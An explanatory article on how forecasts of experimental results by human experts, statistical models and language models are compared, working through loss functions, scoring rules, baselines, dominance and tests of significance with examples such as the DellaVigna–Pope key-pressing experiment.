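# Human Experts and Statistical Models as Predictors of Experimental Results

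## What is being compared

A forecast of an experimental result is a statement of what an experiment will find, made before the forecaster knows the outcome. A forecaster can be a person, a group or a program. Researchers have collected forecasts from professors, students and online workers, computed them from statistical models fitted to earlier data and, more recently, asked for them from large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They compare forecasters by measuring their errors against the same results. Psychologists have compared professionals' judgment with statistical formulas since the 1920s, before this method was used on experiments.

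In May 2015, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope recruited 9,861 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For a flat dollar, each worker alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for every pair. DellaVigna and Pope randomly assigned each worker to one of 18 groups, whose instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. Workers with no bonus averaged 1,521 points, those offered 1 cent per 100 points averaged 2,029, and those offered 10 cents per 100 points averaged 2,175. One question for a forecaster is how many points workers will average when offered 4 cents per 100 points.

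In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) showed the three averages above to 208 academic experts, including behavioral economists and psychologists, and asked them this question. The experts' average answer was 2,057, which was 75 points below the workers' actual score of 2,132. Individual experts were off by 88 points on average.

DellaVigna and Pope answered the same question with a formula in a companion paper, *What Motivates Effort?* (2017). The formula assumes that a worker keeps pressing until the fatigue of earning another point outweighs the money and satisfaction it brings. It contains three unknown numbers: how much workers care about points when nobody pays for them, how steeply fatigue rises with effort, and a scaling factor. They chose the values that reproduce the three known averages and then entered a 4-cent bonus. The formula gave 2,116 points, 16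 too low. This is a very small trained model, meaning a model fitted to data from earlier cases or experiments of the same kind. Other trained models use data from hundreds of experiments.

Researchers commonly get predictions from language models in one of two ways. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the registered plan of a study and asked them directly for the size of the effect and a range around it. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each version of a survey experiment as many different Americans might, then compared the simulated answers across versions. Direct questioning seems the better fit for a key-pressing task. But nobody can now run a fair test on the 4-cent question, because the score of 2,132 has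 been in print since 2016 and may be in the web text a model was trained on. Researchers call this data leakage, and it is why language models need newer test questions than people did.

### Effects, losses and risk

The workers without a bonus are the control group, which shows what happens without the intervention. The treatment effect is the difference the intervention makes compared with that group, here 2,132 minus 1,521, or 611 points. Because chance alone decided who got the bonus, the difference can be attributed to the bonus and not to the kind of people who received it.

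Points scored in a keyboard task cannot be compared directly with gym visits or vaccination rates, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviation (SD) units. They divide the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely individual results spread around their average. In DellaVigna and Pope's pilot study, the standard deviation was about 740 points, so the 4-cent bonus had an effect of roughly 0.83 SD. Researchers must also choose which standard deviation to divide by. Vivalt preferred the one measured before the intervention, and when a study did not report it, she used the control group's or another documented figure.

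A forecast is out-of-sample when the case it concerns was not used to build or tune the forecaster. The effort formula reproduces the averages for 0, 1 and 10 cents exactly, but its three adjustable numbers can always be made to fit three averages of this kind, so only the 4-cent group tested it.

Loss is the penalty for one forecast once the result is known. It can be the size of the error or its square, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. The comparison should also include some simple rules. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, drew straight lines between the three known averages and used them to make the other forecasts. For 4 cents, the line gives about 2,078. An even simpler rule is to predict no effect.

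| Forecaster | Forecast (points) | Miss (points) | Miss (SD units) | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 208 experts | 2,057 | 75 | 0.10 | 5,625 |
| Effort formula | 2,116 | 16 | 0.02 | 256 |
| Straight line | 2,078 | 54 | 0.07 | 2,916 |
| No effect | 1,521 | 611 | 0.83 | 373,321 |

The formula's error is about a fifth of the experts', and its squared error is about a twentieth of theirs. The straight line also did better than the experts' average on this question.

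A forecaster's risk is the expected loss over all the cases of interest. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it by the average loss on a set of test cases. This requires some idea of what the cases of interest are. For an experiment on getting gym members to exercise more, Bowen describes them as the sort of interventions that researchers would try in such a study. Comparative risk is one forecaster's risk compared with another's on the same cases.

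### The steps of a fair comparison

All forecasters should face the same cases, because some results are much easier to forecast than others. Vivalt tested GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, on 36 papers that appeared from January 2026 onward, and its mean squared error was 0.0323 in squared SD units. On the 21 of those papers that appeared from May onward, its error was 0.0233. She could test the newer GPT-6 Astra only on those 21, because its training data ran to the end of April, and its error was 0.0213. That is about 9 percent lower than GPT-5.5's error on the same papers, but it would look a third lower if compared with GPT-5.5's error on all 36.

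The forecasters should also have comparable information. DellaVigna and Pope's experts and formula worked from the same three averages. Bowen acknowledges that one of his comparisons does not meet this standard. Psychologists had estimated how likely 44 published findings were to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and Bowen compared their estimates with a regression fitted to the results of those repeated studies. He keeps it as a benchmark for later attempts.

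Forecasts have to be on record before anyone who could pass on the results knows them. DellaVigna and Pope needed to show the experts the results of three groups, so they ran the experiment first but did not look at the other 15 results until the end of September 2015, after the academic experts had answered. Until then, a research assistant ran a script that reported only the sample size and the three averages. This protection was weaker for several groups of students and online workers, who answered between October 2015 and the spring of 2016, because the results were already known to DellaVigna and Pope, and by December the experts had received personal feedback on their forecasts.

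For language models, the equivalent of a locked file is the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the model's training. Vivalt used only papers whose findings first became public after that date, switched off web search, and asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in her sample, but they did recognize some results from papers she had already excluded because of earlier disclosures. The screening therefore helped, but it cannot rule out that the models had seen some of the remaining results.

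Researchers should choose the error measure before they see which forecasters it favors. DellaVigna and Pope registered three measures: the absolute error, the squared error, and the number of forecasts within 100 points of the truth. They later added a measure of how well each forecaster ranked the treatments from least to most effective. Individual online workers' forecasts were off by 272 points on average, compared with 169 for the experts, but the workers ranked the treatments just as well. Both measures are valid, so a researcher who chose one after seeing the results could report either that the experts did better or that the two groups did equally well.

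Telling forecasters how they will be scored also helps. DellaVigna and Pope offered five randomly drawn participants $1,000 minus a two-hundredth of their mean squared error, a prize that is largest for someone who states the average they really expect. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for games in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, with all forecasters told in advance that squared error would count. The registered plan also included a rule for discarding absurd answers, which removed two laypeople's forecasts that lay outside the permitted range.

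The errors also need a baseline, a simple rule that a useful forecaster ought to beat. The experts missed by 169 points on average. Random guesses between 1,000 and 2,500 points miss by 416 on average, but random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200 miss by only 225, so the experts' lead over chance is about 247 points or about 55, depending on how well-informed the guesses are. Vivalt's baselines were a forecast of zero for every effect and the average effect in all the other papers in her sample. They scored 0.0400 and 0.0348 on the May papers, against GPT-6 Astra's 0.0213.

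Finally, a comparison needs enough cases to tell skill from luck. On the 4-cent question, the formula missed by 16 points. The standard error of the measured average, which is the typical error from testing 562 workers instead of everyone, was larger, at about 26 points. Even a forecast of the true average could easily have missed by 16 points. The experts' 75-point miss is harder to attribute to sampling error, but one question is still not enough to show that formulas beat experts.

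A large number of forecasts does not make up for a shortage of separate results. Over the 15 groups in the same experiment, one version of Bowen's straight-line rule had an average squared loss of 34,639, almost a third lower than the economists' 49,884. The economists had supplied some 3,000 forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bowen accounts for noise in the measured results and for the possibility that other treatments or other economists would have given a different answer. Vivalt has a similar problem with 862 questions from 21 papers, because questions about the same study tend to be easy or hard together. She therefore averages the errors within each paper first and gives every paper equal weight.

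### Why the comparison matters

Researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, imagine a team that helps a city recruit a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas for reaching minority applicants but only enough people to test three. If it has kept a record of its members' past forecasts, it can give more weight to those who have done well and drop the ideas they rate as hopeless. Researchers already rely on forecasts to make such choices, whether or not they record them. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects and found that forecasters overestimate effects on average, although the average forecast is still quite informative about the actual effect. They also show how forecasts, once corrected for this overestimation,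 can make an experiment more likely to detect a real effect.

Recorded forecasts also show whether a result is surprising. Readers often say they knew a finding all along, and journals seldom publish findings of no effect. DellaVigna and colleagues propose comparing each result with what experts had predicted, instead of with zero, as is usual. In the key-pressing experiment, one group earned a single cent per 1,000 points, which some psychologists would expect to insult people and lower their effort. The experts predicted 1,657 points on average, but the workers scored 1,883, which was a surprise to the profession and the experts' largest miss in the experiment. The formula assumes that small payments do no such harm and had predicted 1,893, so anyone who trusted it would not have been surprised.

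Often no experiment has been or will be run. An economist who advises an agency to reword a letter is forecasting the effect of the new wording, as DellaVigna and Pope point out, and the agency has to decide whether to believe the forecast. The alternative to the adviser is another forecaster, so the relevant comparison is between their errors. DellaVigna and Pope tested one alternative, the published literature, by deriving forecasts from 42 earlier papers on treatments like theirs. The average error was more than twice that of the experts' average forecast. Few of those papers could have been a close match, since only one had used workers from the same marketplace for a similar treatment. Vivalt similarly argues that where trials are missing, language models' forecasts only have to be better than people's. Her evidence comes from studies with detailed written plans, though, and she concedes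 that these may be the easiest to forecast. Errors would probably be larger for a decision-maker with a vague idea and no plan.

### Predicting people and predicting experiments

This subject draws on two bodies of research. In the first, from psychology and medicine, the forecaster typically has a file on one person and predicts an outcome for that person, such as whether a patient will relapse. Researchers call the prediction clinical when someone combines the facts informally and mechanical when a fixed rule combines them. Paul Meehl's 1954 book made the comparison between the two methods famous. In the second body of research, which dates mostly from 2016 onward, forecasters read the plan of an experiment and predict its results.

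Whether a patient relapsed is a fact that somebody can, in principle, look up, whereas a treatment effect is a difference between the averages of two groups. It can't be observed in any single participant, because each worker pressed the keys under only one set of instructions. Experimenters can only estimate it, so even the "right answer" contains some error. Averages vary less than individual results, though. A forecaster who knew that the 4-cent group would average 2,132, and gave that number for every worker in it, would still have missed the typical worker by several hundred points. For testing predictions, a hospital may have thousands of files, while Vivalt's search for suitable new experiments ended with 36 papers.

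Skill at predicting what individuals will do need not carry over to predicting treatment effects. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests language models trained on the pilot stage of a vaccination trial. The models reproduced the vaccination rate in each group and, where the questionnaire covered attitudes, predicted who was likely to get vaccinated. The paper still scores treatment effects separately from individual predictions, because imitating what people do is different from predicting how they respond to an intervention. Suppose that half the people in a trial already intend to get vaccinated and that a text message persuades another two in every hundred. Someone who knows everyone's intentions will predict correctly for 98 of every 100 people who receive the message, but may not know whether it works.

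## Loss, risk and who counts as more accurate

To say that one forecaster is more accurate than another, researchers have to specify a set of cases and a penalty for being wrong, both of which appear in the formula for risk.

Let X stand for the information a forecaster has about a case, such as the plan of an experiment, and let Y stand for the result. The forecaster f turns X into a forecast f(X), and the loss for that forecast is L(Y, f(X)). The risk is then

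R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))]

where E means the average over all the cases of interest. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, apply this formula to a language model and to trained models. It works equally well for a human expert, since it depends only on the forecasts and not on how the forecaster arrived at them.

Bowen defines comparative risk as the scientists' expected loss minus the model's, so a positive number favors the model. When outcomes have different units, researchers can instead divide one risk by the other. In one of Bowen's data sets, 90 people from behavioral science companies forecast how much each of 53 programs would increase weekly gym visits. Their risk was 6.02, while a rule that always predicts no effect had a risk of 0.03. In another, 237 behavioral scientists forecast the results of trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test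 small changes in wording or presentation. The risks were 54.59 for the scientists and 7.48 for the no-effect rule. The differences are about 6 squared gym visits and 47 squared percentage points, so they can't be meaningfully compared. The ratios are about 200 and 7. But ratios swing widely when the denominator is tiny. The 95 percent interval around the 0.03 runs from 0.01 to 0.05, so the ratio of 200 could easily be 120 or 600.

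Gao and colleagues express comparative risk as the number of cases a model must be trained on before its risk falls to that of a language model with no such training. Using an American household survey, they estimate this number at about 20 people for predicting hourly wages and about 600 for predicting who owns a home.

### The best forecast under each loss

A forecaster who is unsure of the result has to decide which single number to state, and the best choice depends on the loss.

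| Loss | Penalty | Forecast with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | (forecast − result)² | Mean |
| Absolute error | Size of (forecast − result) | Median |
| Zero-one | 0 for the right category, 1 for a wrong one | Most likely category |
| Brier | (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 | True probability |
| Logarithmic | Minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened | True probability |

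Suppose an intervention has an 80 percent chance of an effect of 0.05 SD and a 20 percent chance of an effect of 0.40 SD. The mean is 0.12 and the median is 0.05. Two people who agree on these probabilities may still make different predictions, one stating the mean and the other the median. The mean has the lower expected squared error (0.0196 versus 0.0245), but the median has the lower expected absolute error (0.07 versus 0.112). The gap between mean and median matters for experiments because an intervention that usually does little may occasionally do a lot.

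Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed how badly this can mislead. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of an asset value that is usually small but sometimes jumps. A forecaster he calls the statistician knew the process behind the values and stated the true mean for each day. A pessimist said 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Stating the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median on any given day was less than half the mean. Another forecaster who knew the process and stated the median had an absolute error of 0.86.

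Gneiting concludes that researchers should either tell forecasters the loss in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and then use a loss that suits it. Forecasters asked only for their "best prediction" may give a mean, a median or something more cautious, and nobody can tell which. He also reports that 44 to 52 percent of respondents used absolute percentage error in three of the four business surveys he lists. Percentage error is a poor choice for treatment effects because it divides by the result, which is often close to zero.

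Zero-one loss applies to forecasts of categories, such as "works" and "does not work". It treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they rarely are. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) therefore gives separate weights to false alarms, misses and the two kinds of correct answer, and then calculates the difference in risk between people who decide with an AI system and people who decide alone. The weights affect which forecast is best. If missing an effective intervention is four times as bad as running a useless one, a forecaster should say "works" whenever the probability that it works is above one in five.

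Forecasters can state a probability instead of choosing a category. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected Brier loss is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is unavoidable and the second is zero only when p equals q, as *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, also explains. For a study with a 30 percent chance of replicating, the lowest possible expected loss is 0.21. Stating 70 percent gives an expected loss of 0.37, and stating 50 percent gives 0.25. Statisticians call the Brier loss a proper scoring rule because forecasters minimize the loss they expect by stating the probability they believe.

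The logarithmic loss is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Suppose two forecasters predict ten studies, five of which replicate. One gives 95 percent to the correct outcome nine times and 1 percent to it once. The other gives 65 percent to the correct outcome every time. The first has the lower Brier loss, 0.100 against 0.123, but the second has the lower logarithmic loss, 0.431 against 0.507. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that every proper rule puts a perfect forecaster first, but different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite number of cases. They recommend choosing the rule to suit the application. They also describe the continuous ranked probability score, which is for forecasts that assign probabilities across a range of possible results. It equals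 the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

### Three forecasters and three winners

The same thing happens with forecasts of treatment effects. Suppose five experiments have true effects of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 SD, measured without sampling noise. Forecaster A always predicts three times the true effect. Forecaster B always predicts 0.15. Forecaster C is exactly right about the first four but predicts 0.05 for the last.

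| Forecaster | Forecasts | Correlation with true effects | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60, 1.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.15 each time | undefined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| C | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.0245 |

A's errors are 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80, which give an MAE of 0.30 and an MSE of 0.17. B's errors are 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.25, which give an MAE of 0.12 and an MSE of 0.02. C's only error is 0.35. Its MAE is 0.07, lower than B's, but its MSE is higher because the square of 0.35 (0.1225) is more than the sum of B's squared errors (0.10).

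A does best on correlation, B on squared error and C on absolute error. B's correlation is undefined because the calculation divides by the spread of the forecasts, which is zero for B. A would also come first on a measure of rank order, like the one DellaVigna and Pope added to their registered measures.

B's forecast of 0.15 is the average of the five effects. The median is 0.10, and always predicting 0.10 would have given a lower absolute error than B's forecast (0.11 against 0.12) but a higher squared error (0.0225 against 0.02). Neither constant forecast shows which program works best. A city that could fund only one of the five programs would do best to ask A, who ranks the most effective one first. C would have steered it to the fourth program, which has half the effect.

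### Scale errors and shrinkage

Multiplying all of A's forecasts by one third removes every error. Forecasts that are too large or too small by a constant factor have a scale error. Correcting it by multiplying the forecasts by a number below one is called shrinkage. Correlation is unaffected by scale, which is why A's was already perfect.

The factor does not have to be exactly right. Multiplying A's forecasts by c gives an MSE of (3c − 1)² × 0.0425, where 0.0425 is the average squared true effect. A factor of one half, for example, gives an MSE of 0.0106, about half of B's, and any factor between roughly 0.11 and 0.56 beats B. Shrinkage can't fix C's forecasts, because their problem is one large miss. The best possible factor for C is 1.32, which stretches the forecasts and only reduces the MSE from 0.0245 to 0.0234.

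*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) similarly argues that experts can have valuable information even when an algorithm predicts better. A researcher who compared raw errors would discard A's forecasts.

However, anyone who calculates the factor of one third from the five results has used the test results to build the forecast, so the corrected forecasts are no longer out-of-sample. The factor has to come from earlier experiments and still hold in the new ones, which Bowen's data suggest is difficult. In the nudge-unit trials, scientists forecast an average increase of 4.98 percentage points and the actual average was 1.61, so they were too high by a factor of about three, much like A. In an experiment with text messages about flu vaccination, the forecast was 4.5 people per hundred and the result was 2.1, a factor of about two. In the gym experiment, the forecast was 2.5 extra visits per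 week and the result was about one extra visit every six weeks, a factor of 15. A researcher who divided by three, based on the nudge-unit trials, would have ended up too low for the flu messages and still five times too high for the gym. Dividing by three moves all three forecasts in the right direction, however, and the corrected flu forecast of 1.5 is closer to 2.1 than the original 4.5.

Real forecasts also contain errors other than scale. In the nudge-unit trials the average overestimate was 3.37 points, which is about 11 when squared, so subtracting 3.37 from every forecast would lower the risk from about 55 to about 43. That is still almost six times the risk of predicting no effect, because most of the error came from the scatter of individual forecasts. Dividing every forecast by a constant works better than subtracting because it reduces the scatter as well as the average, but it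 doesn't make the forecasts any better at identifying which nudges work. The same issue arises with language models, which also tend to overstate effects.

Trained models have scale errors for a different reason. A regression with many predictors and few cases picks up accidental patterns, so its forecasts for new cases are too extreme. *Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026) describes how medical statisticians deal with this by estimating a calibration slope, the factor by which they have to shrink a model's coefficients so that it does not systematically over- or under-predict for new cases. Ridge regression shrinks all coefficients towards zero during fitting. Tipton applied her formulas to a published study that predicted the personalities of 624 people from 1,821 measures of how they used their smartphones. The formulas indicated that ridge regression could be expected to beat a forecast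 of the average, but ordinary regression could not.

### Errors relative to a baseline

An MSE of 0.0245 means little by itself. Out-of-sample R² compares it with the MSE of a baseline:

R² = 1 − (MSE of the forecaster) / (MSE of the baseline)

With B as the baseline, C's R² is 1 − 0.0245/0.02, or −0.23, and A's is 1 − 0.17/0.02, or −7.5. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and there is no lower limit because a forecaster can be worse than the baseline by any amount. When a regression is scored on the data it was fitted to, R² equals the squared correlation between forecasts and results, which is how many readers remember it. Tipton shows that this equality no longer holds out of sample. A's squared correlation is 1 while its R² is −7.5, so a paper that reports only the correlation can make a forecaster look excellent even when stating the average every time would have been more accurate.

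B has an unfair advantage as a baseline, because its forecast of 0.15 is the average of the test results, which nobody could have known beforehand. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*, treat R² as a comparison between two forecasters who both have to learn from limited data. Their baseline is an average estimated from n earlier cases, and its expected squared error is the variance of the results multiplied by (n + 1)/n. For the five experiments this gives 0.03 instead of 0.02, which raises C's R² from −0.23 to 0.18, so C is now better than the baseline. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* avoids the problem by taking the baseline from a first wave of experiments and scoring all forecasters on a second wave.

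Mean absolute scaled error makes a similar comparison using absolute error. It is the forecaster's MAE divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the forecaster beats the baseline. The statisticians Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed it in 2006 for series of measurements over time, with a baseline that repeats the previous value. For experiments, a constant forecast such as B's can serve as the baseline instead. A's scaled error is then 0.30/0.12, or 2.5, and C's is 0.07/0.12, or 0.58. C therefore beats the baseline on scaled absolute error even though it loses to it on R².

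Neither measure takes into account how much improvement was possible. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes one that does, called completeness, which is a model's improvement over the baseline divided by the improvement that the best possible forecaster could achieve with the same information. A model with a completeness of 0.25 has achieved a quarter of the possible improvement. The best forecaster's error is usually above zero, partly because measured results contain sampling noise, so a model with a modest R² can still be nearly complete.

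### Better under every loss that rewards the mean

Squared error is one of many losses for which the mean is the best forecast. The statistician Leonard Savage described the family in 1971. Each member comes from a convex function φ, a curve that never bends downwards, and the loss for a forecast x and a result y is φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where φ′ is the slope of φ. Setting φ(t) = t² gives squared error. The family is infinite, so we can't find out whether one forecaster beats another on all of these losses by checking them one at a time.

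Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, found a way to compare forecasters under all of these losses at once. Suppose an agency adopts a program only if the forecast effect is above a break-even point θ. If the forecast and the true effect are on the same side of θ, the agency decides correctly and loses nothing. If θ lies between them, it decides wrongly and loses the distance between the true effect and θ. Ehm and colleagues prove that every loss in Savage's family is a weighted sum of these simple losses over different values of θ. Squared error weights every θ equally. So if a forecaster's average loss is no higher than a rival's at every θ, that forecaster is at least as good under every loss that rewards the mean. They call this forecast dominance.

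A chart of the average loss against θ is a Murphy diagram, which they named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. These are some of the values for A, B and C:

| Break-even point θ (SD) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

With a break-even point of 0.10, A's forecasts lead the agency to adopt the last four programs. The only mistake is adopting the second program, whose true effect of 0.05 is 0.05 below the break-even point, for an average loss of 0.01 over the five programs. C's forecasts lead the agency to reject the most effective program, for a loss of 0.30, or 0.06 on average. A has the lowest loss, or ties for it, at every break-even point up to about 0.23. Above that, A's exaggerated forecasts lead the agency to adopt programs that aren't worth their cost. The loss curves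 cross, so no forecaster dominates, and A is the best adviser for cheap programs despite an MSE more than eight times B's. If A's forecasts are shrunk by the right factor, they dominate both of the others.

Ehm and colleagues show that, with real data, checking for dominance between two forecasts of a mean only requires comparing the two curves at, and just below, each value that either forecaster stated. Dominance is uncommon. In an artificial example with ten people giving probabilities for 21 events, one person dominated the other in only three of the 45 possible pairs. Dominance is guaranteed when both forecasters make perfect use of what they know and one knows everything the other does and more, but few real forecasters come close to this.

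Ehm and colleagues also used the method to compare US recession probabilities from a survey of professional forecasters with those from a statistical model based on interest rates, over 186 quarters. The professionals had a lower loss at every θ, although the difference was statistically clear only at low values. One likely reason is that they could use news from the current quarter, which the model did not have. The researchers also compared the professionals' inflation forecasts with those from a survey of consumers over 129 quarters. The curves crossed, with consumers doing better at high values of θ, perhaps because their forecasts were closer to the high inflation rates before 1992. None of these differences was statistically clear.

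The same idea explains why the Brier and logarithmic losses ranked the forecasters of the ten replication studies differently. For probabilities, θ runs from 0 to 1. The Brier loss weights all values of θ equally, but the logarithmic loss gives far more weight to values near 0 and 1, where the forecaster who said 1 percent went wrong. Dominance does not determine which forecaster has the lower absolute error, because absolute error rewards the median and so belongs to a different family of losses.

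### Testing whether a difference is real

B's MSE is 0.0045 lower than C's. To judge whether this lead would hold in other experiments, a researcher first calculates the difference in loss for each experiment. C's squared error minus B's is −0.0225, −0.0100, −0.0025, −0.0025 and +0.0600. C did better in four of the five, and B leads only because of the last one. The standard error of the average difference is 0.014, about three times the difference itself, so the lead is no evidence that B is the better forecaster.

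Paired differences matter because an unexpected result raises both forecasters' errors, and subtracting one from the other removes much of the error they share. Hawinkel and colleagues make the same point about R². The errors of the model and the baseline are usually strongly correlated because both are calculated from the same results, so a standard error that ignores this correlation will be wrong.

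*Integrative Experiments* tested predictions on 20 new experiments on cooperation games. The best trained model had an RMSE of 4.52 (95 percent interval 3.35 to 5.69), and the laypeople's average forecast had an RMSE of 6.44 (4.59 to 8.08). Although these intervals overlap, the interval for the difference between the two RMSEs runs from 0.03 to 3.86, which just excludes zero. The interval for the difference between the model and the experts' average forecast runs from −0.10 to 3.71, which just includes zero.

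These intervals come from a bootstrap. The computer draws 20 experiments at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two forecasters' errors on the drawn set. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. With B and C, the same procedure would draw five experiments from five, and C would have the lower error in about 36 percent of the draws. Most of those draws leave out the last experiment.

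Resampling the forecasters instead of the experiments shows only whether other people from the same group would have done as well on these particular experiments. This is true even though there are often hundreds of forecasters and only a handful of experiments. Suppose 500 people all gave B's forecasts and another 500 all gave C's. Every resample of people would produce the same difference of 0.0045, so the interval would have no width. B's group would seem certain to be better, even though that conclusion depends on a single experiment. If the claim is about experiments in general, the uncertainty has to include the choice of experiments. When the forecasters are also a sample from a larger group, it should include the choice of forecasters too.

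A common alternative to the bootstrap is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It divides the average loss difference by its standard error, and a result more than about 2 away from zero is usually considered too large to be chance. For B and C the result is 0.0045/0.014, or about 0.3. Diebold and Mariano developed the test for forecasts made one after another, such as quarterly inflation, where one bad quarter tends to follow another, and their standard error allows for this. Ehm and colleagues use the test to draw the uncertainty bands on their Murphy diagrams.

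Experiments seldom follow one another in time as quarterly data do, but their results can still be correlated. If 20 treatments share one control group and that group happens to score unusually low, all 20 measured effects will be too high. A forecaster who tends to overestimate will then look more accurate than they are on all 20. A researcher should therefore resample whole studies, keeping each study's treatments together.

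## Baselines and the noise in measured results

An MSE of 0.02 can be excellent or useless, depending on the error of a simple baseline on the same cases and the lowest error achievable with the same information. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* with a forecaster who is right 55 percent of the time. That would be a striking success in predicting stock movements from past returns, but a very poor result in predicting the movement of the Earth from the positions of the sun and planets. For treatment effects, noise in the measured results keeps the lowest achievable error above zero.

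### Common baselines

The simplest baseline predicts no effect, so its MSE is the average squared effect in the test set. In Vivalt's sample of new economics papers, this was 0.0856 over all 36 papers and 0.0400 over the 21 papers from May onward. GPT-5.5 also had larger errors on the full set, but its out-of-sample R² against this baseline was higher there (0.62, versus 0.42 on the later papers) because the baseline's error was larger by a greater proportion.

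Another baseline predicts the average effect in earlier studies, which helps if most interventions work a little. The researcher has to decide which studies to include and which direction counts as positive. A program that reduces loneliness and increases well-being has one negative and one positive effect, which may cancel out in the average. Vivalt recalculated her averages with every outcome coded so that positive meant good, and the errors barely changed.

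Researchers without an archive of earlier studies often use the test set itself, taking the average effect in all the other papers as the baseline for each paper. For the largest effect in the five invented experiments (0.40 SD), this baseline is 0.0875, which is 0.3125 too low. Across all five, the MSE is 0.031, compared with 0.02 for forecaster B, whose constant forecast was the average of all five results.

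A baseline gains an even larger unfair advantage if the researcher sorts experiments into categories after seeing the results. Suppose the researcher puts the three smallest effects in one category and the two largest in another, and uses each category's average as its prediction. The MSE falls to 0.005, lower than that of any of the three forecasters in the earlier example. With a separate category for every experiment, the MSE would be zero. Leaving out the paper being predicted prevents most of this, but the baseline still uses results that nobody had at the time of the forecast. Vivalt acknowledges that this may help her baseline if treatment effects change over time.

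A more demanding baseline is a meta-analysis, which combines studies of the same intervention and outcome and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The common random-effects version weights each study by one divided by the sum of its squared standard error and the variance of the true effects across studies. Vivalt applied this to an older collection of 635 evaluations of development programs, such as studies of how cash transfers affect school enrollment. For the 47 combinations of intervention and outcome with at least three papers, she predicted each paper's result from the others in its group, with an MSE of 0.0949.

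GPT-6 Astra's MSE of 0.0213 on the May papers is 78 percent lower than the meta-analysis's MSE on the older collection, but the older collection had larger effects. When Vivalt rescaled those effects to the same typical size as the new ones, the meta-analysis's MSE was 0.0352. The language model's lead shrank to 40 percent and was no longer statistically clear. This comparison is still rough because the two forecasters were predicting different studies. A researcher could also improve the meta-analysis by using information about each study, such as its setting, though Vivalt reports that the most useful characteristic typically explained only about 10 percent of the variance between studies.

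Like other baselines, a trained model can be too weak. Gao and colleagues ask how much data a trained model needs to match a language model. They point out that a very restrictive model may never match it, however much data it gets, which would make the language model seem worth an infinite amount of data. They recommend choosing a model that suits the problem.

### Correcting for sampling error

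A measured effect Y is the true effect τ plus a sampling error ε, which arises because the experiment included some people and not others. With 200 people in the treatment group and 200 in the control group, the squared standard error in SD units is 1/200 + 1/200, or 0.01, so the standard error is 0.1. Someone who forecast the true effect exactly would still typically miss the measured effect by about 0.1.

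For a forecast f, the squared error is

(f − Y)² = (f − τ)² − 2(f − τ)ε + ε²

If the sampling error is zero on average and unrelated to the forecast, the middle term averages out to zero. The average of ε² is the squared standard error, SE². The expected squared error is therefore

E[(f − Y)²] = (f − τ)² + SE²

Subtracting the squared standard error of each measured effect from the forecast's squared error, then averaging over the test set, estimates the mean squared error (MSE) against the true effects. If two forecasters have MSEs of 0.020 and 0.030 against the measured effects, and the average squared standard error is 0.010, their estimated MSEs against the true effects are 0.010 and 0.020.

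| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE against measured effects | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.67 |
| MSE against true effects | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.50 |

The noise adds 0.010 to both errors, so removing it leaves the difference between them the same. But the ratio changes, with the first forecaster's error falling from two-thirds of the second's to half. Any measure that divides one error by another, including out-of-sample R², also changes.

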